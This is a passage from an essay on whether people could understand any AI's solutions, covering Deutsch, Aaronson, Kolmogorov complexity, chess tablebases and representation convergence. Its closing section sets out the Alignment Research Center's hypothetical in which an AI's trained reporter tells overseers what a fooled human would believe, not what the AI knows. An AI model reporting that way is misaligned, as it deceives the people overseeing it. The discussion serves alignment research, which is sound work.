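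Deutsch gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed and memory, we can get them from computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If the claim is that we lack something else, he argued, it amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

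Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He also argued that even if some concepts needed a special piece of hardware, such as a part of the brain for love or for mathematical insight, an artificial device could do the same job for a person who lacked it. His reason was that any such part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, which the device could compute.

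A new brain part is a much greater aid than a notebook. Deutsch also told Patel that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by rewiring its neurons, though he thought this would be highly immoral. If we allow aids this large, even a chimpanzee could understand quantum theory, so Rees's comparison no longer gives us reason to worry, but it also no longer shows what people can understand as they are.

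The other half of Deutsch's view, about software, is that people are "universal explainers", able to reach any explanation that any other entity could reach. Patel objected that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they learnt enough of the culture it belongs to. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that people differ in cognitive power. Except in cases of brain damage, Deutsch explains a failure to understand by what the person has learnt so far, as the weak claim does. But this makes his view very hard to test, since he can attribute any failure to learning that hasn't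 happened yet.

### Aaronson's slow motion

In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson disputed the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compared it to expecting some machines to be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, an expectation we know to be mistaken. Humans who thought at ten thousand times our clock rate would be impressive, he argued, but we could still understand their history if we played it in extreme slow motion.

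In 2012 he turned this into a conjecture that, for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is a constant k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He called this a strong guess, based essentially on the Church-Turing thesis, and allowed that k could be something like 10²⁰.

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so at a factor of 10²⁰ a person would need about 3.2 trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thought. Trying every code of the twenty-digit lock would take just as long. With smaller values of k, a person would need far less time. The table takes 10⁴ from Aaronson's fast human and 10⁶ from a student of complexity theory who writes online as lazygraduatestudent.

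| Value of k | Time to follow one second of the AI's thought | Time to follow one hour of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years |
| 10⁶ | 11.6 days | 114 years |
| 10²⁰ | 3.2 trillion years | 11 quadrillion years |

If people were 10⁴ times slower than the machine, a team of analysts could work through the few minutes that mattered most, but if they were 10²⁰ times slower, nobody could get through the first second. Aaronson's conjecture would still make the strong claim false in both cases, because that claim allows people any amount of time.

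Aaronson conjectures that there is some k for each AI, but the conjecture allows that no single k is large enough for all of them. People who had built the tools to keep up with one system might need a k a thousand times larger for its successor.

### Finite people with finite paper

The second premise assumes enough paper and time. Strictly speaking, a universal machine needs an unlimited tape, which no brain or computer has. Yampolskiy argues that some possible minds are too large for us ever to fully understand. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and these minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold two), we can't give each state of a larger mind its own state in ours.

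But we don't usually understand things state by state. The machine that adds one to a binary number can start from infinitely many tapes, and a reader who has followed the example above knows what it will do with each one, because a single rule covers them all. Yampolskiy's argument does apply to a mind whose states follow no rule simpler than a complete list. But he would need to show that advanced AIs are like that, and he can't do so with the pigeonhole principle.

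People can also add to their own memory. The essayist Gwern, arguing with lazygraduatestudent, saw no reason to think that a human with 80 billion neurons could exactly simulate an AI with 160 billion. lazygraduatestudent replied that in theory they could, with some pencil and paper. alanf, who defends Deutsch on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people someday know how to write an AI as capable as a person, they will be able to simulate it too, so any limit on their understanding must come from something other than speed and memory. Any AI that people build is also finite and runs on hardware that they could build again.

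This is a good reply if the question is what people can compute. But a simulation on external hardware is in effect a second copy of the AI, and its owners may understand neither the copy nor the original.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

The argument is weakest where it goes from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A six-year-old could learn the rule for adding one and get every answer right without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. She couldn't work the rule out again if she forgot it, or notice if someone had taught her a slightly wrong one.

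Simulating an AI by hand would take far longer than running it on a computer, but it wouldn't require any more insight. The part of a Turing machine that follows the rules is a finite automaton, and only the tape makes the machine universal. A person who worked through an AI's program on paper would be doing the automaton's job, and everything distinctive about that AI would be in the symbols on the paper. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about neural networks, which underlie most modern AI. He writes that one can in principle convert any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, but that this would make it only "human-readable not human-understandable".

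If following the rules were enough for understanding, other animals could understand too. lazygraduatestudent claimed that universality makes a difference, since clever humans can learn to carry out a brute-force search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and chimpanzees can't. Gwern asked for evidence that a chimpanzee couldn't learn a Turing machine's rules. lazygraduatestudent replied that teaching must involve some understanding, and that universality was only meant as an analogy for a milestone such as formal reasoning. Gwern still thought that a chimpanzee could follow the rules, and that perhaps a raven or an ant mound could too, given indefinite time. Treating universality as only an analogy weakens the argument considerably, because Turing's result is about following rules, and nobody has a comparable theorem about formal reasoning or understanding.

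The difference matters a great deal for oversight. Suppose someone works through a biology program by hand and arrives at the sequence of a new protein. They now have exactly the letters the program would have printed, but they still don't know whether the protein would cure a disease or cause one, which an overseer has to know.

They could also predict the program's output in any new case by working through its steps again. Correct predictions are normally the best sign that someone has represented a solution, but here they come from running the solution itself. A fairer test would be whether they can predict what the program will do without going through every step, or how its output would differ if one part of it changed.

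One reply in defence of the argument comes from the psychologists Rule and Piantadosi, who say they don't mean mechanical rule-following. They hold that people can synthesise, execute and even analyse "effectively any computation", and point out that people who learn universal programming languages can also reason about how programs behave. People can certainly do this for many programs, but Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Neither people nor an AI can therefore analyse every program in this sense, but this leaves open how much further an AI might get in practice.

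Deutsch avoids the objection differently, because he never treated computing and explaining as the same ability. As alanf points out, Deutsch's book allows for levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which would make no sense if every universal computer could explain everything. Deutsch called it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer. The six-year-old is therefore not a counterexample to his view, but Turing's theorem doesn't prove it either, so he has to rely on his claim that any limit to explanation would be arbitrary. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan thinks Rees's view is more scientific, since natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He also cites physicists' bafflement at quantum mechanics, but they can represent that theory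 without understanding it.

lazygraduatestudent also offers some evidence from experience. There seems to be no proof, even by a genius, that a decent mathematics student couldn't understand after enough work. Gwern responded by pointing to the students who drop out and to the abc conjecture, for which a long and disputed proof had left experts unable to agree. Neither example proves much. Students may leave because they run out of time or interest, and a proof that experts can't follow may simply be wrong. There is a bigger problem with the original observation, which is that it concerned proofs that human beings had found. We would expect those to be within human reach whatever was true of a machine's proofs.

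### A universal language of thought

The argument has a psychological version that relies less on pencil and paper. Fodor, the philosopher who thought that our minds were bounded, also proposed that people think in an inner "language of thought", with basic concepts and ways of combining them. For example, a mind can build the concept of lifting from CAUSE, GO and UP, since x lifts y when x causes y to go up.

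Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a language more expressive than one they already know. He assumed that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about its content and testing it against examples. A learner can already express any concept that combines old ones, but can't state a hypothesis about a new basic concept without already having that concept. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, since no program written in Python can make Python express something it couldn't express before. If Fodor was right, and our inner language lacks something that an AI's concepts require, then no teacher could supply it, which is the strong claim.

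Rule and Piantadosi accept that our expressive power can't grow, but they think it is already as great as it can be. If the mind is a computation, its concepts are computations too, and a universal language of thought can express every computation. They conclude that we can express any concept that a computing system can have, which includes every concept inside an AI. Their argument is therefore stronger when applied to AI than it would be against Hofweber, whose ineffable facts need not be anything a machine could compute.

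That leaves the question of whether our language of thought is universal. Rule and Piantadosi argue that it is, because people provably could not use universal formalisms, or reason about them, if their own minds were not universal. This doesn't seem to follow, because people generally work with such systems on paper or a screen, and even a finite automaton becomes universal when it has the right rules and a tape. The evidence shows that people with tools are universal, which is enough for a claim that permits tools, but it doesn't show that people are universal without them.

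Being able to express a concept is also much less than having it. The English alphabet can express every proof that anyone will ever publish in English, but this is little help to someone who needs one of them. The psychologist Susan Carey made a similar objection to the idea that we possess every concept our minds could form, calling possession in that sense "unproblematic, but empty". Rule and Piantadosi agree. They describe learning as picking out a useful computation from all the possible ones, which takes information that the learner must get from somewhere. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, likewise proposes programs as a universal way to represent concepts, but treats whether such a representation is enough for complex reasoning as a separate question.

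Rule and Piantadosi also explain how chunking lets people learn concepts that they couldn't express before, despite their limited mental resources. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once and meets a concept that needs six. It can't express the concept directly, but it can group the symbols into two sets of three, name each set and then combine the two names.

Repeated chunking greatly reduces how much a person has to learn when the parts of a concept repeat. If each name stands for five simpler symbols, ten levels of names can cover 5¹⁰ basic symbols, or nearly ten million. If all the chunks at each level are the same, the learner needs only ten names. If they are all different, the learner needs about 2.4 million, which would take about 670 years at ten a day. The inner language can express both concepts, but one person could learn only the first.

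### Faster machines and better ones

This dispute closely matches Bostrom's distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't. Aaronson's conjecture implies that any quality superintelligence would look like a speed superintelligence to someone patient enough. Deutsch similarly reduces all our hardware limits to speed and memory. Gwern thinks the history of our own species is evidence against this. He argues that a human will think of things a chimpanzee never would, however fast its brain ran, and that a notepad can't replace another hundred billion neurons.

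Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask what a difference in quality would consist of. Suppose someone who can add but has never learnt to multiply needs the product of two twenty-digit numbers. They could get it by repeated addition, but that might take nearly 10²⁰ additions, or about 3.2 trillion years at one a second. A schoolchild who knows long multiplication needs 400 single-digit products and some adding up, and could finish in an hour or so. The child is quicker because of a better method, not a faster brain, and the other person could learn that method within a few weeks.

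So k varies with the methods the slower party has learnt, and a good lesson can reduce it enormously. A machine could be far superior in quality and still be fully within human reach if its advantage came from a method that people could learn. Universality doesn't guarantee that people could learn it, because the method might be millions of steps long, with no part that a teacher could shorten.

Yampolskiy predicts that people won't be able to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, not concepts by difficulty. Long multiplication once took expertise, but most ten-year-olds can now learn it. His prediction could still be right about some concepts, but IQ scores give no reason to believe it.

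### What universality leaves open

Universality implies that for any solution S an AI could compute, there are aids A and a budget B that let a person carry out every step of S. So the strong claim is false if the standard G is carrying out the steps. The popular idea that an AI's thoughts are made of operations no human could perform is also false. Anyone who still defends the strong claim has to set a higher standard and explain why people could never meet it.

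To meet the standard of representation, people would need a kind of universality that covers explanations as well as computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tried to state what this would involve in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Their field, mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings. They write C_M for the concepts a machine can understand and C_H for those a human can. People might come to understand some concepts that are in C_M but not in C_H through effort, translation or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones people could never understand "alien concepts".

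Their "strong principle of explanatory optimism" holds that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour if that intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". A weaker version covers only most of the important behaviour. They model the idea on Deutsch and on the Church-Turing thesis, but they present it as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. Without that definition, nobody can yet prove or disprove that people belong to the same class as a given machine.

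The weak principle would be enough for many purposes, though not always for oversight. If people understood 99 per cent of what drove a system's behaviour, the harmful part could still be in the remaining one per cent.

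## Solutions that have no short description

A person may be able to state every step of a solution and still have no summary of it short enough to think with. The rook sacrifice would be like this if the only full explanation for it were the set of all the lines of play that can follow. Such cases lie between the strong and weak claims. People have the concepts they need to understand each step, but teaching may not help because there may be nothing shorter than the full solution to teach.

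### How to measure a description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, also called its description length, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can print "01" half a million times, and another can print the first million digits of π, although they look patternless. But a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have to contain them, so it will be about as long as the results themselves. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a translator from one language to another adds a fixed length.

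Most objects are like the coin tosses, and one can prove this by counting. Consider rules that take ten yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, such as a rule for approving loans based on ten facts about the applicant. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of inputs. A rule has to give one of two answers for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules. The number of descriptions that are at most 100 bits long is

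1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1

and each description can pick out at most one rule. So fewer than one rule in 10²⁷⁷ has a description that short. Allowing 1,000 bits hardly helps, since at most about one rule in eight million has a description of that length or less. For nearly all rules, the best description is about as long as the full list of 1,024 answers.

With ten inputs this is a minor obstacle, because the 1,024 answers fit on a sheet of paper. With forty inputs, the list would have about 1.1 trillion entries, and reading one entry a second would take someone about 35,000 years. They could still look up any single case quickly, but if the rule had no shorter description, no general statement about it would save them from having to look up each case.

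Showing that a particular solution has no short description is much harder. No program can work out the description length of every object. If one could, a second program could use it to check all possible texts in order and print the first one whose description length was over a billion bits. The two programs together would describe that text, and they would presumably be far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. So a short account of a machine's solution may exist even if nobody has found one.

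*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by the mathematician Asvin G., discusses a puzzle with a short explanation that people can easily miss. The task is to remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes. Every attempt fails, and you learn almost nothing from one failure about the next attempt. Proving the task impossible doesn't require an enormous list of failures, because a count of the colours is enough. Each domino covers one light square and one dark one, but the two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

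### Why a trained network is not a random rule

The counting argument covers all possible rules, but people rarely want a rule picked at random. A trained neural network is a finite description of the rule it follows. A network with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, is 16 billion bits long, or two gigabytes. If it has 100 yes-or-no inputs, it gives an answer in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases, and a full list of those answers would be nearly 10²⁰ times as long as the network. So the network's rule belongs to the tiny minority of rules that can be greatly compressed.

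A machine can learn a rule from examples only if the rule has some pattern. If a rule is random, the answers in half the cases carry no information about the other half, so a network trained on the first half could only guess at the rest. A machine could store such a rule as a list of answers, but it would understand the rule no better than a person with the same list. The most extreme cases in the counting argument are therefore poor examples of what people fear, which is that a machine will understand something they can't.

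However, a description can be extremely short compared with a full list and still be far too long for a person. Reading a billion parameters at one per second, without stopping, would take about 32 years, and the reader would probably still have no idea what any of them did. Aaronson's factor k, the factor by which a machine would have to be slowed down for a person to follow it, doesn't capture this difficulty, because the reader is also limited by how much they can keep track of at once.

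So the objection rules out the worst cases but leaves a very wide range, because a compressible rule can fit in one sentence or take two gigabytes. The weak claim depends on whether the longer rules have summaries that a person could learn, which description length alone doesn't determine.

### What people can hold in mind

Asvin G. writes that people can hold only "a handful of items" in working memory and can't reliably follow long chains of reasoning. He thinks this is why human mathematics relies so heavily on concepts. We put a lot of effort into finding a good idea so that the remaining search is short enough for us.

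The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can handle by asking them to interpret graphs of interactions. Variables interact when the effect of one depends on another. For example, fertiliser may increase a crop by an amount that depends on the rainfall, and the difference that rainfall makes may in turn depend on the soil. Nobody can understand such a relation by studying the variables one at a time. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. The group concluded that people can process at most about four interacting variables together.

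This limit applies to what someone must consider all at once. Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no inputs and answers "yes" whenever an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any one input changes the answer, so all ten variables interact as strongly as possible. But a child can apply the rule by going through the inputs in turn and keeping track of whether the number of "yes" inputs so far is odd or even. Each step requires keeping only two things in mind, the next input and the running result. A rule is beyond unaided working memory only if nobody can find a way to break it into such small steps.

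Learning can also raise the limit through chunking, the grouping of several items under one name. In well-known experiments by Adriaan de Groot, and later by William Chase and Herbert Simon, chess players saw a position for a few seconds and then tried to set it up from memory. Masters can replace most of the pieces from a real game, while beginners manage only a few. If the pieces are scattered at random, most of the masters' advantage disappears. Masters do better on real positions because they recognise familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as one item, not because they have better memories in general.

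The random boards also show that chunking helps little with something that has no short description, because too few of its patterns repeat. Chunking shifts most of the load from working memory to long-term memory, which has far more room. But the learner still has to learn the chunks and how they fit together, and together these contain at least as much information as the shortest description.

### Chess endings worked out backwards

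The best-known examples of perfect but baffling solutions come from endgame tablebases. These are databases that give, for every possible position with a certain set of chess pieces, the result with perfect play and usually the number of moves needed to reach it. Computers build them by working backwards from checkmate:

1. List every legal position with those pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
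2. Mark every position in which Black is already checkmated.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark.

The round in which the program marks a position gives its distance from mate. When a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in the table for the smaller ending. Once it has also marked Black's wins, the remaining positions must be draws.

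The lists grow quickly. For king and queen against king, symmetry reduces the black king to ten squares, and the white king then has at most 60 squares and the queen 62, which gives at most 37,200 positions. Each further piece multiplies the number by about sixty. *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002), an article by the chess software company ChessBase, is named after the number of positions with White to move in the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights. White wins about 70 per cent of them, and the hardest win takes 262 moves.

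The number 262 is how many moves White makes if White always plays for the quickest mate and Black for the slowest. Lewis Stiller, who computed this ending in 1991, measured the distance to conversion, which here means the first capture that leaves White with a smaller ending that is also won. From the hardest position, conversion took 243 moves, and mate followed at move 246. But Black had been trying only to delay the capture. In 2000 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, and Peter Karrer calculated the distance to mate from the same position and found that Black could hold out for 16 more moves by leaving Stiller's line at move 205. At some points in the 262 moves, White has more than one winning move, but the others win more slowly.

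Even so, White has very little freedom. According to ChessBase, eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only ones that keep the win, as are all ten from move 125 to move 134. Small changes in the position also have large effects. If the black king starts one square to the left, White mates in 121 moves, and if it starts on any of three other nearby squares, the game is a draw. White can seem to make no progress for dozens of moves, then hem in the knights, then let them go for another thirty or forty moves.

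Experts who played through the moves couldn't explain them. Helmut Conrady, a German journalist who found the position with Thompson's help, wrote that only Caissa, the goddess of chess, knew why the first move was the right one. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learnt the game the day before. ChessBase thought it "quite likely that nobody will ever understand" their point, but allowed that a few decades of intense work might prove this wrong.

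That last remark is the weak claim, and nobody seems to have tested it. The ending rarely occurs in real games, and a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would rule out most of these long wins. Few players therefore have any reason to spend decades studying them.

A person could memorise the 262 moves, which fit on a page, but Black can choose a different reply at almost every turn, so White needs a rule that covers billions of positions. Such rules clearly have some regularity. The most compact tables for all six-piece endings store about 3.8 trillion positions in 160 gigabytes, roughly a third of a bit for each. If the results were random, it would take more than one and a half bits just to record each one as a win, a draw or a loss. But 160 gigabytes printed at 2,000 characters a page would still fill 80 million pages.

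### Short programs and usable descriptions

By Kolmogorov's measure, however, every tablebase has a short description. The rules of chess and the five steps above are enough to generate it, and a programmer could write them out in a modest number of pages. Kolmogorov's measure doesn't count how long the program runs. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time an object's shortest description takes to produce it. A tablebase is deep because its short program has to run for a long time. A record of coin tosses has a long description, but it is shallow because the program only has to copy it out.

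A person can use a description only if it is short enough to learn and quick enough to apply. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino analyse the trade-off between memory and calculation in chess endings. The title refers to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. They argue that the experiment is irrelevant to Turing's general test of intelligence, but that something equivalent applies to playing a single chess ending, since a person with the right table could play it perfectly without understanding anything about it.

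The AI researcher Donald Michie used the term "human window" for the range between too much memory and too much calculation, where people can follow what a program is doing. The table applies the idea to an endgame.

| Form of the solution | What one has to store | Work for each move | Who could use it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess alone | A few pages | A search that may go hundreds of moves deep | Nobody |
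| A tablebase | Up to billions of entries | One look-up for each legal move | Nobody |
| A learnt method, if there is one | Perhaps a chapter | A few minutes of thought | A trained player |

The rook-and-knight ending therefore lacks a description of the third kind. Even a compact description isn't enough by itself. Asvin G. objects that description length leaves out what makes a concept good, such as how well it guides a search and whether it leads to new questions. The shortest program that plays an ending well might be too tangled for anyone to learn from.

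### Attempts to learn from the tables

Researchers began looking for usable descriptions in the early 1980s. Michie (1982) described tests of ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that learns decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a position that leads to a verdict. The tests used patterns from rook against knight that chess masters recognise easily but programmers had found effectively impossible to write as rules. A tree can give the right verdict every time and still be useless to a player if the order of its questions makes no sense to them. Researchers therefore also tried structured induction, in which an expert first divides the problem into named parts and the program then learns a small tree for each.

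They had less success with two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position that was taken to be a draw by players, who also thought the ending in general was drawn. In the 1980s Thompson's database showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight and 78 to mate. John Roycroft, a British expert on composed endings, tried to master the ending by studying the database. Michie and Ivan Bratko used the case to consider how people might turn such data into knowledge. The work did not produce a compact method for winning from every won position.

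A few people working on one ending for a few years is too little evidence to show that no method exists. It does show that unlimited access to perfect answers does not guarantee that people will learn a method. A tablebase contains only results, with no concepts for people to learn, unlike AlphaZero, a chess program that learns from its own games.

Players did much better with queen against rook. This ending has about 1.9 million positions, and the queen can force mate or the win of the rook within 31 moves. Thompson once invited two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try to win it against his database. They failed repeatedly, although every position they reached was a win for them. Players learn never to separate the rook from its king, so the machine's defence seemed bizarre to them. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed to win within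 the fifty moves allowed. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how Peter Leko, a future grandmaster, failed against the computer at the age of 14. He worked out the winning method in his head that night and played it without a mistake the next morning.

These are anecdotes about very gifted players, but they show that an expert's first failure proves little. The method they needed is also easy to describe. The player with the queen drives the rook through a series of defensive set-ups towards a position that the French player Philidor published in 1777. If it is the turn of Black, who has the rook, the rook has to leave its king, and the queen soon wins it by attacking king and rook at once. If it is White's turn, three queen moves bring back the same position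 with Black to move. A player who knows a few such positions, and how to get from one to the next, doesn't need to know the others.

The British grandmaster John Nunn did this kind of work on a larger scale. In three books between 1992 and 1995, he used Thompson's databases to analyse more than twenty endings and explain them for players. He picked out important positions and typical plans, and corrected older theory where the tables had refuted it. At the end of the third book, he was confident that people would keep finding ways to explain endings in more human terms. His success is better evidence than Roycroft's difficulties, because a working method proves that one exists for that ending, whereas a failed search may have missed one. But Nunn could choose endings that looked promising, so we can't infer from his results how often a usable method exists.

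### Perfect play and good play

Browne's fifty moves were far more than perfect play would have needed, but he still won the rook. People have also learnt to solve the Rubik's cube without learning the shortest solutions. Computers have shown that no position needs more than 20 turns, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 turns, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences and working through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side.

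Whether a good but imperfect solution is enough depends on how many mistakes the problem allows. The side with the queen can waste many moves and still win. But in the 262-move line, the two stretches that ChessBase describes contain 21 positions where only one move preserves the win. A player who found the right move nine times out of ten would get through all 21 only about 11 per cent of the time. But the line's starting position is the worst of nearly 18 billion, and a player might learn to win many of the easier ones.

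So perfect play in some endings may have no summary that a person could use, although nobody has proved this for any ending that players care about. People can often still learn to play these endings well. Browne had represented a solution close to the perfect one, much as the student with the pendulum learnt a formula that holds only for small swings. But a close solution may be of very little use where a single mistake loses everything.

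## Whether people and machines form the same concepts

The length of a solution depends partly on the concepts available for describing it. The domino puzzle, for example, has a short solution only for someone who thinks of counting colours. A machine's solution might likewise be short in the machine's concepts but far too long to follow in ours.

If very different learners form the same concepts, then people probably have or could acquire the concepts behind any given machine solution, which makes the strong claim about that solution less likely. Evidence that learners form different concepts would be less informative, because people can often learn concepts they didn't form themselves.

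### Concepts as directions

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a map, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Networks often store a concept as a direction in this space, and activations further along that direction indicate that the concept is more strongly present.

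Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 5) for pictures of dogs and (1, 4) for other pictures. The difference, (2, 1), is an estimate of the "dog" direction. To score a new picture with activations (4, 2), we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results, which gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. The average dog picture scores 11 and the average other picture scores 6, so the new picture probably shows a dog. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations and see whether the network behaves as if a dog were there. This tests whether the network uses the direction, which a correlation alone would not establish.

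Anyone who has the direction that represents a concept can measure how strongly the concept is present without knowing what the concept is. Researchers have found such directions in the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach the concepts to grandmasters.

### The case for convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, gives a general reason to expect people and machines to share concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise nearly everything about it that affects distant things. Wentworth hypothesises that most of the world can be summarised like this, that people use these summaries in everyday thought, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, we have the concept of a tree because of how the world is arranged rather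 than because of a peculiarity of our brains.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a machine may get to a natural abstraction before we do. Temperature was as good a summary in the tenth century, when nobody could measure it, as it is now. The details a learner can safely ignore also depend on its task and what it can measure. A weather forecaster can ignore individual molecules, but a drug designer can't. A machine with finer instruments might need summaries that people have never had a use for.

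Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and support it with measurements. They suggest that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. To compare two networks, they take a picture, list the pictures each network places closest to it, and calculate the share of pictures that appear on both lists. They average this share over many pictures to get a score between 0 and 1.

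They compared 78 vision models in this way. Models that did well on a range of standard tasks agreed closely with one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The two kinds of model agree when pictures that are neighbours for the vision model have captions that are neighbours for the language model. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16.

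Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for the trend. Fewer representations will work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to contain the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which certain networks learn to place things close together according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

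similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If snow appears in one scene in 100 and sledges in one in 1,000, they would appear together by chance in one scene in 100,000. If they appear together in one in 10,000, which is ten times as often, their similarity is log 10. In the idealised world, every event has exactly one picture and one description, so pictures and text give the same frequencies and so the same similarities. Real captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech. Consistent with this, more detailed captions gave higher agreement.

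One test compared two sets of colour similarities, one calculated from how often colours occur together in images and the other learnt by language models from text. Both sets roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colours. This is good evidence of convergence on a concept that people already have.

### What the measurements support

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common measures give higher scores to networks with longer lists of activations, even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and the best match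 among that many can score high by chance.

To correct for this, they shuffled the data many times so that, for example, pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the score each time. They counted agreement as real only if it was higher than the shuffled data produced. If the original score was the best of many layer pairs, they also took the best pair from each shuffle. After this correction, the convergence on measures of overall arrangement largely disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between those neighbours.

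For unrelated networks, the expected neighbour score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours on each list and n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,001 pictures, that is 0.01. A score of 0.16 would be far above this chance level, but fewer than two neighbours in ten would match. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

Researchers still disagree about what is converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons of local and overall agreement changed both the scale and the kind of structure at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes the lack of consensus on what the shared "Platonic object" would be.

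The more serious limitation for the strong claim is that these studies mostly compare machines with each other, and those machines learnt from photographs and text that people produced. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a more direct test. If brains share the same ideal representation, anything that brings models closer to it should also bring them closer to recorded brain activity. But we would still learn little from a match on ordinary language about a concept that solves a problem no person has solved.

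Huh and colleagues also make an exception for systems with a single purpose, such as predicting protein structure, which may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. Such systems have produced some of the best-known superhuman results, so the evidence for convergence is weakest where people most often make the strong claim.

### A machine whose picture of the world differs from ours

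The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, examined what could go wrong if people and machines form different concepts. Its 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI guarding a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people use those predictions to choose a plan. But a thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal activations might then encode that the diamond is gone, while the people watching see nothing wrong.

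The obvious remedy is to train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions from those activations. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the AI represents into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe, so it gives the wrong answer whenever that person has been fooled.

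Translating what an AI knows into human terms is easy if the AI has a direction in its activations for "the diamond is in the vault". If it represents the vault in unfamiliar terms, such as the positions of atoms, translating may be harder than imitating what a person would say, and training may then favour imitation. Researchers call this difference between how the AI and people represent the world an ontology mismatch.

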